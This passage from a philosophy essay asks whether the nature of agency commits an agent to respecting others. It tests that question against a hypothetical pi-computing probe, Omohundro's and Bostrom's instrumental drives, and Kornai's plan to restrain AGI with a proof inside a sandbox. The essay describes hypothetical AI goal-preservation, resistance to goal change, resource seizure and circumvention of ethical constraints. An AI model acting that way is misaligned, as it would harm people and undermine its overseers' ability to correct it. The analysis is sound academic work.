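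Korsgaard's other argument tries to close this gap by looking at how people deliberate together. When she and a student arrange a meeting, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision. If the student has a class at three, that is a reason for both of them not to meet then. If either fails to turn up, both have failed to do what they set out to do. This sort of cooperation requires respect, but people could avoid it, or abandon it as soon as exploiting their partner benefited them more. Korsgaard replies that every agent has to cooperate with herself, because she depends on her later self to finish what she starts. Korsgaard also argues that an agent cannot decide to respect only herself, because who she is depends partly on choices she has not yet made.

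Korsgaard uses a case from Derek Parfit to illustrate the need to cooperate with oneself. A young socialist nobleman in Russia will one day inherit large estates. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself. In her view, he fails as an agent because he treats his future reasons as obstacles.

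By Omohundro's and Bostrom's standards, the nobleman is sensibly protecting his present goal against a foreseeable threat, just as the chess robot does when it refuses to let anyone add checkers to its goals. Korsgaard, by contrast, sees him as failing to be a unified agent.

Korsgaard's verdict is hard to defend. Garnett points out that even a very virtuous woman might learn that she will become corrupt, and might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. Korsgaard would say that this woman sees the change as a decline, whereas the nobleman merely expects to have different values. But Garnett shows that private reasons allow the same judgement. If the nobleman believes that each nobleman owes his land to his own serfs, he can condemn his future self for keeping the land without thinking that his reason to give it away has any force for anyone else. An agent who holds himself to a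 standard over time needs the standard to last, but doesn't need others to share it.

The move from oneself to everyone else is no more secure. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, imagines settlers who have just begun to build houses on the prairie. If one suggests building a duplex, the neighbour can say that she would rather work on her own house, although nobody has settled exactly where it will end. In the same way, people can decline to share their deliberations with a stranger before they have fully settled who they are. Walden adds that a group can have a vague boundary and still clearly exclude some people. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but a man with a quarter of a million hairs is definitely not bald. These objections seem decisive against the argument as Walden reconstructs it. The probe might have to cooperate with its later self,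 and perhaps with its copies, without having to cooperate with the planet's inhabitants.

### Two kinds of unity

Korsgaard might still show that moral principles hold an agent together better than any others do. Her best-known example of poor unity is Jeremy, a student who thwarts each impulse by following the next. He sits down to study, feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him inside, where he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer and is in too much pain to study.

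Garnett asks what is disunited about Jeremy. He has a principle, which is to act on his strongest desire, and he follows it all evening. A much more admirable student, with excellent principles, could have had the same evening and gotten nothing done if he needed to pass the exam, had finally found a rare book for his father, and was in love with the friend.

Garnett thinks that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. In the thin sense, an agent is unified if it has any principle that speaks for the whole of it, and the argument against particularistic willing is about this kind of unity. The richer sense is the unity that the just person has and Jeremy lacks. Korsgaard needs this richer unity to come in degrees, partly so that bad actions can still count as actions, but she also needs a separate argument that every agent must aim at it. A house has to hold together in some way, yet Frank Gehry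 designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts clash, and that does not make it defective.

The tyrant is an even harder case for Korsgaard. She follows Plato in treating him as less unified than Jeremy, but a man who pursues only power is not distracted from his goal, as Jeremy is by a bookshop. Chappell offers her some help by suggesting that very wicked people are seldom very effective in real life. Hitler, at least in his later years, stayed in bed until ten, spent his mornings ranting at his generals and slept through the afternoons. This is slight evidence, and it applies only to human beings, not to machines.

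Cummiskey grants Korsgaard all of this, and also assumes that acting commits us to public reasons. He asks why a unified agent could not be a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by how much good they bring about overall. Korsgaard objects that maximising a good is a substantive goal, while the basic principles of reason have to be formal. We use them to test our maxims, and they don't set our goals. Cummiskey replies that a goal can pass the test. Kant himself thought that reason requires us to promote the happiness of others. If everyone became a consequentialist, there would be more good in the world, so the principle is not self-defeating. A consequentialist's reasons are also public, because each person's good gives everyone a reason to act.

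Korsgaard also objects that nobody can run her own mind on consequentialist lines. If you resolve to believe whatever is most useful, you first have to find out which beliefs really are useful, so truth has to come before usefulness. Cummiskey answers that this is a point about how to deliberate, and leaves open what makes an action right. He also doubts that holding a self together always requires more truth. Jill Price, who has an extraordinary memory for the events of her own life, has written that she forgets so little of her past that she cannot make a story out of it as other people do.

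Cummiskey treats the question as open, and he is not defending agents like the probe, which gives no weight to anyone's good. A consequentialist probe would count the inhabitants' interests along with everyone else's, but it would still take their energy if that produced the most good overall. So even if acting did commit every agent to caring about others, Korsgaard would need a further argument to show that agents must respect others' freedom as a limit on what they may do to them.

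### Agency as social from the start

Walden thinks Korsgaard has trouble extending her argument to other people because she starts with someone who could be an agent on her own. He starts with what it takes to have an intention. In his example, Nigel intends to blow up Windsor Castle. Nigel's own opinion is not enough to make this intention about Windsor Castle rather than Buckingham Palace, since a bad guidebook may have made him confuse the two. Walden thinks the target of the intention must depend partly on facts that others could observe, such as where Nigel plants his bombs. An observer can learn his intention from these facts only by trying to make sense of him as an agent. Walden concludes that someone can be an agent only if a fully informed interpreter could make sense of what she does.

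This does not yet require an agent to have any particular attitude to her interpreters, so Walden turns to agents who reflect, and who have to take account of what makes their actions possible. A man who plans to lift the moon with a garden trowel has overlooked a physical fact, while a man who tries to umpire a baseball game from the bleachers has overlooked somebody else's authority. Walden thinks that making sense to others is more like the second case, because it depends on a shared practice in which every reasoner has some standing. A reflective agent therefore has to recognise other people's authority to tell her that she is not making sense. They interpret her with their whole capacity for reasoning, including their moral judgement, and Walden concludes that she cannot consistently respect this capacity and ignore their complaint when she robs them.

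In Walden's own example, the mugging makes perfect sense to the victim, which is a problem for his argument. The probe's seizure of energy would also make sense to the inhabitants once they knew about pi. Walden replies that judgements about what makes sense and judgements about what is wrong support each other in a rational mind. But we often trust people's judgement on one matter without trusting it on every related matter. The probe may not need to trust the inhabitants at all, since Walden requires only that a fully informed interpreter could understand it. He also admits that the mugger's reasons might outweigh the victim's complaint. So if his argument works, the probe must consider the inhabitants' objections, but it may still have sufficient reason to take their energy.

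Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, follows the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel in arguing that no one could become an agent alone. We learn to step back from our inclinations through other people, who challenge our sense of what matters. We recognise them as able to judge such things, and they recognise us in the same way. Samuel worries that Korsgaard's account turns duties to other people into duties to oneself. If I promise myself to smile at strangers more and then fail to smile at one, I have broken a promise about him, but I owed him nothing. Respect for others might be like that promise if its whole basis is my need to hold myself together. This is less of a danger if agency already consists partly in relations with others.

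Yet Samuel also doubts that anyone can deduce a detailed morality from agency, even from social agency. A capacity for language helps explain why someone speaks English, but the same capacity could have led to Spanish. Likewise, people recognise one another in particular institutions that might have been different. A judge, for example, can pass sentence only if the others in the courtroom recognise her as the judge. Samuel thinks that even the status of being a person, with a claim on all other persons, is the unfinished result of a long history in which separate communities grew together. This account gives other agents a more secure place than Korsgaard's argument does, but it does not support her claim that every agent must respect every other. A community of probes could fully recognise one another without recognising the inhabitants of a planet they had just reached.

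### Could one goal unify the probe?

The probe easily avoids particularistic willing because its principle, to do whatever produces the most digits of pi, applies on every occasion. It uses effective means and would never spend an evening as Jeremy does. Cummiskey raises a difficulty for people with many ends, which is that the instrumental principle does not settle how to fit those ends together and the categorical imperative only rules some of them out. The probe avoids this difficulty because it has only one end. In Garnett's thin sense, it is about as unified as an agent could be.

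Korsgaard could say that the principle is not the probe's own, because its designers put it there. But she accepts that people are born into families and cultures they did not choose, and make these identities their own by endorsing them. The probe might examine its goal and endorse it too. If it did so only because this would lead to more digits, she could object that it had not stepped back far enough. Garnett's point about reflection applies here as well, since human beings also have to stop reflecting somewhere.

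Korsgaard does better to appeal to the Content Argument. The probe's principle seems to bind only agents that care about pi, in which case it is not a law for every rational being. How the probe could respond depends on what it wants. If it wants to compute the digits itself, its reasons are private. It can grant that a rival probe has an equally good reason to seize the same energy, which puts the two in the position of the people who want to shoot each other. If it wants the digits to exist, no matter who computes them, it could claim that everyone has a reason to produce them, including the inhabitants, who ought to hand over their energy. Its reasons would then look public, but it would deny that the inhabitants' wish to heat their houses gives anyone a reason to act.

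To show that the probe is mistaken, Korsgaard would have to show that digits of pi matter only because some agent cares about them, because what the inhabitants care about would then have the same claim to matter. She tries to show this with her argument from valuing one's own humanity. Her appeal to unity cannot show it, because the probe is just as unified whether or not it gives the inhabitants any weight.

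## Arguments from what every agent needs to what every agent is owed

The probe is a problem for Korsgaard partly because it may not value itself. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth started instead from what agents need. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and must therefore accept that every agent has a right to them. Omohundro and Bostrom also begin with things that help an agent whatever its goal, but Gewirth uses them to argue for duties to others.

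For Gewirth, an agent must do more than select behaviour that brings about ends. It must act voluntarily for purposes it has chosen, and be able to reason about what it is doing. A simple chess program would not qualify, but the probe might, and the argument is most interesting if it does.

### From purposes to rights

Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, presents a version of the argument that Gewirth endorsed. It follows the reasoning of an agent called Albert:

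1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I value that purpose enough to pursue it, so I regard it as good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them from me against my will.
6. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent, so I must accept that every other agent has it too.

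The second step does not require Albert to think his purpose is morally good. A burglar, for example, can value getting into the house without thinking it morally good to do so. The conclusion, which Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that agents should respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being.

Beyleveld defends the last step by supposing that Albert ties his right to something other than agency, such as being clever. Albert then has to admit that he would lose the right if he became less clever. But he would still be an agent, and according to the fifth step any agent has to claim the right. So he cannot make it depend on cleverness, and he has to grant it to Brenda, who is also an agent.

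All this concerns what Albert has to accept. Beyleveld thinks that if Albert rejects the conclusion, he misunderstands what it is to be an agent but is still one. Albert can also give up his own protection, so if the probe agrees to be destroyed so that an identical probe can carry on computing pi, nobody violates its rights. The inhabitants of the planet have not agreed to freeze, so the probe would violate their rights by taking the energy that heats their houses. Gewirth also thought that agents have a right to help when they cannot secure these goods by their own efforts.

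### Two lists of useful things

Beyleveld calls something a generic condition of agency if losing it would damage one's ability to act, or to act successfully, whatever one's purposes. His examples are life, health, the food, clothing and shelter they require, freedom of action, enough mental equilibrium to act on one's wishes, and accurate information. This list overlaps with Bostrom's five convergent values but differs from them in several places.

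| Bostrom's value | Nearest generic good | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Life and health | Close, though a copy with the same goal may serve Bostrom's agent just as well |
| Goal-content integrity | None | Freedom of action includes freedom to take up new goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Mental equilibrium and accurate information | Gewirth's agent needs enough of these to act well, while Bostrom's usually has reason to get more |
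| Technological perfection | None | Better tools help, but people can act without them |
| Resource acquisition | Food, clothing and shelter | Gewirth's list covers what health requires, while Bostrom's agent may have reason to keep gathering |
| None | Freedom of action | Bostrom has no separate entry for it, though an agent that resists confinement is protecting it |

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) regards Gewirth's freedom and well-being as a subset of Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental goals. That is roughly right for life, health and information. Kornai adds that Gewirth's claim is stronger, because Gewirth thinks these goods are necessary for action, whereas Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's goals are mostly just useful.

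Gewirth needs the stronger claim. If agents had a right to whatever would help with any purpose, the probe would have a right to take the inhabitants' energy and they would have a right to keep it. Limiting rights to necessities avoids many such conflicts. But the limit is hard to maintain, because Beyleveld's definition includes things an agent can act without, though less successfully, and a probe with less energy will be less successful at almost anything it tries.

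### A proof that a computer can check

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof and can verify this one in under a second on a standard laptop. They wanted to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth, and along the way they uncovered premises he had left unstated.

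An added premise connects goodness with obligation: if something is a necessary good for an agent and is possible, then it ought to be the case. "Necessary" here means roughly "by definition", so the premise does not cover things an agent merely happens to want. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say this is the weakest premise they could find for the purpose.

Another strengthens the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can". In the stronger version, if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. If Albert ought to keep himself healthy, for example, then it ought to be possible for him to do so. The argument needs this principle to get from Albert's obligation to pursue his own well-being to an obligation on others not to prevent it.

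They also had to assume that anyone who is an agent is essentially one. In the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, this means that anyone who is an agent from his own point of view is an agent from everybody else's. Brenda therefore cannot escape the conclusion by failing to recognise Albert as an agent. Recognition may be much harder between people and machines.

The premise about interference is odder, because it implies that whenever a state of affairs is impossible in the actual circumstances, somebody is interfering with it. On this premise, if a drought makes it impossible for a farmer to stay healthy, somebody must be interfering with her health. This makes it easy to get from "her health ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with it", but it blurs the difference between misfortune and wrongdoing.

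From these premises, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove that every agent has to accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The step from "I" to everyone is ordinary logic, because the premises apply to any individual and so a proof about one holds for all. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

The premise about goodness is the one to reject, at least as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote it. It also appears in their later version, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth’s Proof* (2026). They express it as a conditional obligation that applies to every possible state of affairs: given that the state of affairs is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case. But their logic allows no obligations that depend on an impossible condition, and "necessarily good" holds either in all situations or in none. The premise can therefore be true only if every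 possible state of affairs is necessarily good for everyone.

That includes Albert lacking freedom and well-being, so the same steps prove both that he ought to have them and that he ought to lack them. The logic allows conflicting obligations, so the program that tests the premises for consistency finds no inconsistency. The formal proof also never uses the assumption that Albert acts for a purpose, so it would give the same right to an individual that had never done anything.

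An ordinary "if" can fix the problem. The premise becomes "if something is necessarily good for an agent, and it might or might not be the case, then it ought to be the case." The conclusion still follows, and the proof now depends on Albert's acting and on agency being essential to him. But obligations in this logic are still not assigned to anyone, so the formula for "Albert ought to have his freedom" does not distinguish an "ought" that guides only Albert from one that also binds Brenda. The premise therefore lets Gewirth move from what is good for Albert to what simply ought to be so, and his critics object to that step.

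### Needing something and being owed it

Bernard Williams made the best-known objection of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He constructed an argument like Gewirth's and accepted its last step, that if being an agent were enough to give Albert a right, it would also be enough to give Brenda one. But he denied that Albert has to claim a right at all.

Albert needs his freedom for his own purposes, so he has good reason to resist anyone who tries to take it. Brenda does not share those purposes, and his need does not have to give her a reason to do anything. He can refuse to grant her a right to interfere without claiming a right against her, because he can decline to talk about rights at all. Similarly, the probe could guard its processors against an attack as it would against a meteor shower, without thinking that the attacker had wronged it.

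Williams also thought the argument would prove too much. Albert wants freedom because he wants to achieve his purposes. If wanting something for that reason justified claiming a right to it, he could claim a right to succeed at everything he tried.

Beyleveld agrees that this defeats the argument Williams constructed, but denies that it is Gewirth's. On Beyleveld's reading, Albert appeals to the instrumental principle, which he has to accept to understand himself as an agent, and not to how much he wants his freedom. Since he needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, the principle requires him to defend them unless he is willing to suffer the damage. Beyleveld thinks Kantians such as Korsgaard should welcome this, because they already hold that the instrumental principle binds every agent, whatever its ends.

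This gives Albert a firm reason to defend himself. Beyleveld offers a way to extend the argument to Brenda without relying on the disputed claim to a right. Albert must accept that he ought to defend his own freedom, and that Brenda, by the same reasoning, must accept that she ought to defend hers. He has to accept this about Brenda because he is an agent. Beyleveld infers that Albert must regard his own agency as the reason Brenda ought to defend her freedom. If so, his agency gives her authority over herself, and he cannot consistently ignore that authority.

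The inference looks mistaken. The reason Albert has to believe something about Brenda need not be what makes it true. Anyone who understands arithmetic has to accept that seven is prime, but seven is not prime because somebody understands arithmetic. Chess is a closer comparison, since each player has to accept that she ought to protect her king and that her opponent ought to protect his. It doesn't follow that she should leave his king alone. Beyleveld could answer that people can stop playing chess but can't so easily stop being agents. That would make Albert's duty to defend himself harder to escape, but it would not make that duty one he owes to Brenda.

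Korsgaard also argues against Gewirth that, even if consistency forced her to treat you well, she might owe that duty to herself, with you merely as the person it concerns. Beyleveld replies that Brenda can release Albert from his duty by consenting to what he does, which suggests that he owes the duty to her. This is a good answer for anyone who already accepts that Albert has the duty, but Williams disputes that earlier step, and Beyleveld does not overcome his objection.

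### Kornai's proposal to restrain machines with a proof

Kornai hoped that Gewirth's argument could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as capable as people across most tasks, from threatening humanity. He estimated that this requires no more than one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations. Physicists know even their best-measured quantities to only about twelve digits, so he gave up on physical safeguards and looked for a mathematical guarantee, like the proof that no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass. If somebody proved Gewirth's principle with the same certainty, Kornai thought, it would bind any machine able to follow the proof, whatever that machine wanted. For such machines, it would override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

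The comparison with geometry is misleading because no machine can square the circle, but a machine that tries to take somebody's energy may well succeed, even if Gewirth has proved that it ought not to. A proof about what agents must accept restrains only those that act on what they accept. A laptop can verify Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof in under a second, but doing so does not change how the laptop behaves.

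Kornai concedes three difficulties that would remain even if Gewirth's argument were flawless. One is that machines might not recognise human beings as agents, much as people disregard the purposes of fish. He suggests building the ability to do so into them, or proving that an agent ought to give anything that behaves like an agent the benefit of the doubt. Beyleveld argues for the second option on the grounds that treating a mere automaton as an agent violates nobody's rights, but treating an agent as an automaton may be terrible. This argument helps only with an agent that already accepts that agents have rights. Giving the benefit of the doubt could also be burdensome, since many things behave a little like agents.

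Kornai's second difficulty is that an agent may accept a contradiction and carry on. People deceive themselves all the time, and he sees no reason to expect machines to be free of inner conflict.

The third concerns whether the logic behind the proof is reliable and whether machines would keep using it. Kornai hopes for a theorem showing that any system of reasoning that outdoes the one used in the proof also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage over machines that rejected it, and could restrain them. Kornai does not prove this theorem. Even if someone did, a machine could use the best available logic to predict its rivals and still ignore the moral conclusion.

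Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) develop the plan in *Safety without alignment*. They doubt that designers can reliably give machines human values, partly because people disagree so much about values, and they expect any such values to fade as machines evolve. But they think rationality can only grow, because more rational machines will beat less rational ones. They therefore want to base a machine's ethics on its ability to reason.

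They propose to develop such machines in a sandbox, a closed environment where a machine can act only through a theorem prover, so that it "cannot manufacture paperclips". The machine would work through four series of problems in order: logical formulas, word problems, classical mathematics, and moral reasoning.

Kornai and colleagues recognise that skill at proofs may not be enough. They call the remaining difficulty Hume's problem, after Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Their machines would combine a part that reasons with a part that seeks rewards, and one may have to control the other. For the machine to be ethical, they say, a principle such as Gewirth's might have to override the reward-seeking part. They plan to find out by experiment which arrangement works best. The plan's safety depends largely on the answer, because a machine whose reasoning served its other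 goals could prove Gewirth's principle and then work out how to get around it.

### Michael Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive duties to others from desires, which would make those duties easier to act on. Leffler's *The Constitution of Constitutivism* (2019) sets out his argument in three steps. Smith first treats agents as things with a function, like toasters. A good toaster toasts bread well, and a good agent is good at forming true beliefs and getting what it wants.

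These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a shopkeeper wants so badly to believe his business is healthy that he stops looking at the accounts. His desire has damaged his ability to know the truth. If he hid the accounts last year, his earlier self is interfering with his reasoning today. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would strongly desire not to interfere with its own reasoning, now or later, and to help its future self reason well. People can also help or hinder each other's thinking, so Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to care only about our own, and he extends the desire to everyone's reasoning.

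The last step uses Smith's theory that we have reason to do what an idealised version of ourselves would want us to do. If every ideal agent wants to help and not interfere, every actual agent has a reason to do the same. The probe would have a reason to leave the inhabitants enough energy to live and think, even if it actually wanted only more digits.

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) raises two main objections. Lindeman sets out both and tries to answer them in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*. The first is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An agent may be an excellent example of its kind without being the fully rational adviser whose desires determine what we have reason to do. Lindeman replies that a good adviser needs protection from wishful thinking, because otherwise its judgements about what is desirable would be right only by luck. So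 any desire that an excellent agent must have in order to think clearly is one the adviser must have too.

Bukoski's other objection is that Smith assumes what he needs to prove. Smith assumes that an ideal agent does whatever it can to stay ideal, but a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target. Smith also seems to assume that an agent's relation to other people is relevantly like its relation to its future self, which an egoist denies.

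Lindeman replies that even the missile's guidance system must last until its job is done, and that an agent's job, realising its desires, is never done. People do not finish caring for their friends, for example. An agent therefore needs to keep its abilities in working order indefinitely. This fits the probe well, since pi has infinitely many digits and the probe's task never ends.

Lindeman extends the argument to other people on the grounds that agents depend on one another. If the probe damages the inhabitants' ability to think, it may one day need their help and not get it. That may be extremely unlikely, but Lindeman says an ideal agent must have whatever it could possibly need to stay ideal, as far as it can control this. Any agent might someday depend on any other person, so the ideal agent wants to help everyone and hinder no one.

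However, if remote possibilities count, the probe must consider remote dangers too. The inhabitants might one day repair it, which is a reason to protect their abilities, or they might invent a weapon that destroys its ability to think, which is a reason to disable them. Lindeman's standard gives the probe no way to choose between these reasons, and once it compares probabilities, it returns to the calculation Bostrom would expect.

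Leffler's simpler objection is that an ideal agent may not need these desires at all. It could reason well because it follows a principle of coherence, or because its wishes cannot distort its beliefs. Designers might build a machine whose goals had no influence on how it judged evidence. Such a machine would not need a desire to protect its own reasoning, so it would have no such desire to extend to anyone else.

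In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still thinks the nature of agency can explain how we can criticise people's basic desires, although he now rejects the explanation he gave in his earlier book. If he is right, a probe that wanted only digits could be criticised for what it wants as well as for how it pursues it. But his argument from wishful thinking has not shown that indifference to others would make such a probe reason any worse.

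### Kant on talents and mutual aid

Kant gives two arguments of this kind in the *Groundwork*. One concerns a man who is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents. Kant admits that a world in which everyone lived like this could exist, but he thinks a rational being cannot will such a world. A rational being necessarily wants its abilities developed, he argues, because they are useful for all sorts of possible purposes.

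This is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to improve their thinking, but Kant has in mind beings who can always take up new ends and therefore cannot know which abilities they will need. A probe that successfully protects its goal will never want anything but digits of pi, so it has a reason to improve at mathematics and engineering but none to learn the violin.

Kant's other example is a man who is doing well and sees people in hardship whom he could easily help. He takes nothing from them, but decides their troubles are none of his business. Kant again allows that everyone could live by this principle. The man could not will that they do, though, because he may need help himself one day, and he would have left himself no hope of getting it.

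Kant argues that the man cannot will that everyone behave as he does. This is not a warning that people will refuse to help him in return, since he might ignore everyone today and still find a generous stranger tomorrow. Someone strong enough never to need help might seem able to will that everyone behave this way, but a Kantian can reply that no finite agent is that secure. An asteroid could cripple the probe and leave it dependent on the people whose energy it took.

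That reply works if the probe is choosing a principle for everyone, including itself. If it is only deciding what to do next, it can weigh the small chance that it will need the inhabitants against the digits it would gain now, and take the energy.

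## Constitutive aims that do not require respect for others

Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith try to derive duties towards other people from the nature of agency. Sharon Street, David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas also think that agency has constitutive norms or aims, but they deny that Kantian morality follows from them.

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, uses the example of driving to show that what follows from a definition depends on what it already includes. If driving means operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the laws. If driving just means operating a vehicle, much less follows. A constitutivist who hopes to persuade sceptics should therefore start from an account of action that nearly everyone accepts.

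### Street and the coherent torturer

Street starts with valuing rather than acting. To value something, in her sense, is to take yourself to have a reason. Suppose a woman says she has a reason to eat tacos and can get them only at Taco Bell, but has no reason at all to go there. Street thinks that if the woman is fully aware of all this, she does not count as valuing tacos, rather than valuing them and making an ordinary mistake about her reasons. The instrumental principle is therefore part of what valuing is.

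Valuing also involves a range of emotions, and particular things strike the valuer as calling for particular responses. But none of this determines what anyone has to value. Street thinks we justify each of our values by appealing to our other values, and that the most we can hope for is that they all fit together.

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula tests Street's view. This emperor values torturing people for fun, knows all the relevant facts, chooses effective means, and has no other values that conflict with torture. The view implies that he has a reason to torture people. It also implies that someone equally coherent might have no reason to save a drowning child, even if doing so would not harm or inconvenience him. Many philosophers think these implications refute the view. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses both Caligula and Parfit's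 man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She replies that such characters would be very unlike any human being, and that once we imagine them in detail, it seems less strange that their reasons differ from ours. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula.

A Kantian would reply that this Caligula is impossible. Street agrees with Kant that nobody can value something while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason to value it. So Caligula must be able to say why torture is worth pursuing. If he says it displays his strength, he must then say why strength matters, and so on. The Kantian thinks these questions can end only when Caligula recognises the value of his own humanity. Since his victims have humanity too, the Kantian concludes that his values were incoherent.

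Street denies that the questions have to end in any single value. Caligula's values can support one another, as ours do. Even if he had to value his own humanity, he could still ask why he should value anyone else's, and Korsgaard's argument that reasons must be shareable is not a good answer. Street seems to be right about this. The Kantian has to show that Caligula contradicts himself, not just that he is horrifying.

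The probe that computes pi is a simpler case than Caligula, because it has only one value, which has no others to conflict with. If the probe feels nothing, it may not value anything in Street's full sense, and then it has no reasons of the kind she describes. If it does value digits, it has a reason to take the inhabitants' energy. Either way, her view gives it no reason to leave that energy to them.

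Leffler's account starts in much the same place, with beliefs, desires and the instrumental principle, but it may be less permissive, because he argues that every agent has reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents. That might protect the inhabitants, however weak, if they were willing to cooperate. But Leffler, like Smith, bases an agent's reasons on what an idealised version of it would desire, so he too needs to show that an idealised version of the probe would want anything besides digits.

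### How the instrumental principle supports the drives

Katsafanas's *Constitutivism* treats the instrumental principle as the best candidate for a constitutive feature of agency. It argues that to act is to aim to bring something about, and that nobody aims to bring something about without aiming to take at least some of the necessary and available means. So everyone who acts aims to take such means.

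Combined with some facts about the world, this principle is almost enough to derive Omohundro's drives. Computing takes energy, and a machine that is switched off computes nothing. A probe that aims to compute as many digits as possible must therefore stay on and gather energy, or it fails by a standard that applies to every agent.

However, the principle covers less than Bostrom's list, because it concerns necessary means and most of the things on the list are merely useful. A probe that wanted only a thousand digits, and already had enough energy to compute them, would not violate the principle by leaving the planet alone.

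The principle also does not tell an agent to keep its goals. Some philosophers are reluctant to say that a terrorist's desire to cause mass casualties gives him a reason to plant a bomb. They prefer to say that rationality requires him either to take the means to his end or to give up the end. He can satisfy this requirement by giving up terrorism, just as the probe could by giving up pi. The probe's reason not to give up pi comes from its present goal, as did the chess robot's reason for refusing to value checkers.

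### Velleman's aim of self-understanding

Velleman thinks that action involves more than taking means to ends. He begins with an observation associated with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves do it. A woman walking to her office, for example, knows where she is going without checking which way she is walking.

Velleman explains this by supposing that people want to know what they are doing, and that they get this knowledge by deciding in advance what to do. A man who would like some coffee will understand what he is doing if he goes to the kitchen and pours himself a cup, but he will be baffled if he pours the whole pot down the sink. His desire to understand himself therefore inclines him to pour the cup. Once he expects to pour it, the same desire inclines him to do so. He knows what he is doing because his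 expectation helped to cause the action.

If all intentional actions come about in this way, the desire for self-understanding is part of what makes them actions. Velleman concludes that self-understanding is a constitutive aim, and that people have better reason to do what makes more sense to them. To someone who asks why she should want to understand herself, he answers that in asking, she is already seeking self-understanding.

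In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman compares people to improvising actors who each play themselves. An actor who shares the stage with others can't make sense of his own part without some idea of theirs. Similarly, a restaurant customer who sits down and waits knows that she is ordering dinner because the waiter and the cook share her idea of what happens in restaurants. If she did something that made no sense to them, their reactions would surprise her, and she would soon lose track of what she was doing. People who live together therefore have reason to settle on familiar ways of doing things and to be understandable to others.

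This gives some support to honesty and reliability, since a life made up of several incompatible stories is hard to understand. But Velleman claims only that such norms "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". A shared way of life can be cruel, and in a slaveholding society masters and slaves may know exactly what to expect of one another. Walden argues that the need to make sense to others gives them some authority over the agent, whereas for Velleman others' understanding matters because it helps the agent understand herself.

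Katsafanas objects that wanting some self-understanding is different from wanting as much as possible. Someone can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular history. Similarly, the man in the kitchen may want to know that he is making coffee without wanting his whole life to make sense. Velleman's argument supports at most the modest desire, but he needs the stronger one to show that people have more reason to do what makes more sense.

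One can also doubt that self-understanding is an aim. Huddleston (2016) points out in *Normativity and the Will to Power* that every action uses some energy, but people do not act in order to use energy. Self-understanding might likewise accompany every action without being anyone's aim. Given these objections, Velleman plausibly explains why people like their lives to make sense, but he does not show that every agent must aim at self-understanding.

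The probe would easily meet Velleman's standard. It takes the energy because energy gets it more digits, and few agents could explain their actions more simply. It can predict what the weaker inhabitants will do, so it does not need to share a way of life with them. If the inhabitants were as strong as the probe and the two sides were going to meet again, familiar practices such as trade would help each side predict the other and so plan its own actions.

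Even a probe with no desire for self-understanding would have some reason to predict its own behaviour, because it could not plan well otherwise. However, it would want rivals to understand it only when that helped the probe. For instance, it might advertise that it always repays its debts but hide where it keeps its spare processors.

### Katsafanas and the will to power

Katsafanas develops an idea of Friedrich Nietzsche's into a theory with two constitutive aims. The first is to be active in what one does. A woman who deliberately snubs a colleague is more active than one who avoids him because of an anxiety she has not noticed. An agent is active in this sense when she approves of what she does and could still approve of it if she learned all her motives. Katsafanas thinks that people who act reflectively have this aim.

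The second aim is what Nietzsche called the will to power, which Katsafanas understands as meeting and overcoming resistance. His argument relies on Nietzsche's idea of a drive, which differs from Omohundro's. A Nietzschean drive aims at a kind of activity, and particular objects are only occasions for that activity. A creative drive, for example, might lead someone to paint a picture, but finishing it satisfies the drive only briefly, and she soon looks for another project. Katsafanas infers that such drives lead people to keep seeking new resistance to overcome. He also claims that all human actions come from drives, and concludes that they all have this aim. As evidence, he cites findings that people are most satisfied by challenges that are neither too easy nor beyond their abilities.

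If the will to power helps motivate everything a person does, she can approve of her actions with full knowledge of her motives only if she approves of the will to power. Katsafanas concludes that she should give up any value that conflicts with it. Robertson explains in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (2017) that this counts against at least some of the values of compassion, equality and altruism that Nietzsche attacked. However, the will to power is not the only source of reasons on this theory. A series of carefully planned murders would involve plenty of resistance, but other reasons can outweigh any reason this provides. Katsafanas thinks his theory can rule out some ethical views without establishing a single correct one.

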